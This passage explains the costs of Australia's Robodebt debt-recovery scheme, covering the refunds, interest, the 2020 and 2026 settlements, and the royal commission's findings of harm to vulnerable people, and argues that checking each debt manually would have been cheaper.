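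The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, many of them among the country's poorest, according to The Independent. The government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, or roughly A$4,000 per person. People had already paid part of that amount. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had unlawfully collected, plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation.

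After a royal commission published its findings in 2023, the victims' lawyers appealed and introduced new claims. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, under which the state pays another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Reuters (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That total includes unpaid debts that the government cancelled, so the state paid out less than this in cash.

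The two payments on top of the refunds total A$587 million, about 78 cents for every dollar the state wrongly collected. That excludes the cost of the courts, the royal commission and the staff who worked through the cases. Having an official check each demand against the person's payslips before sending it would have cost much less, even if the state had sent far fewer demands as a result.

Refunds also did not undo all the harm. Someone may have borrowed money or fallen behind on rent to pay a false debt in 2016, and received the refund years later. The royal commission found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides.
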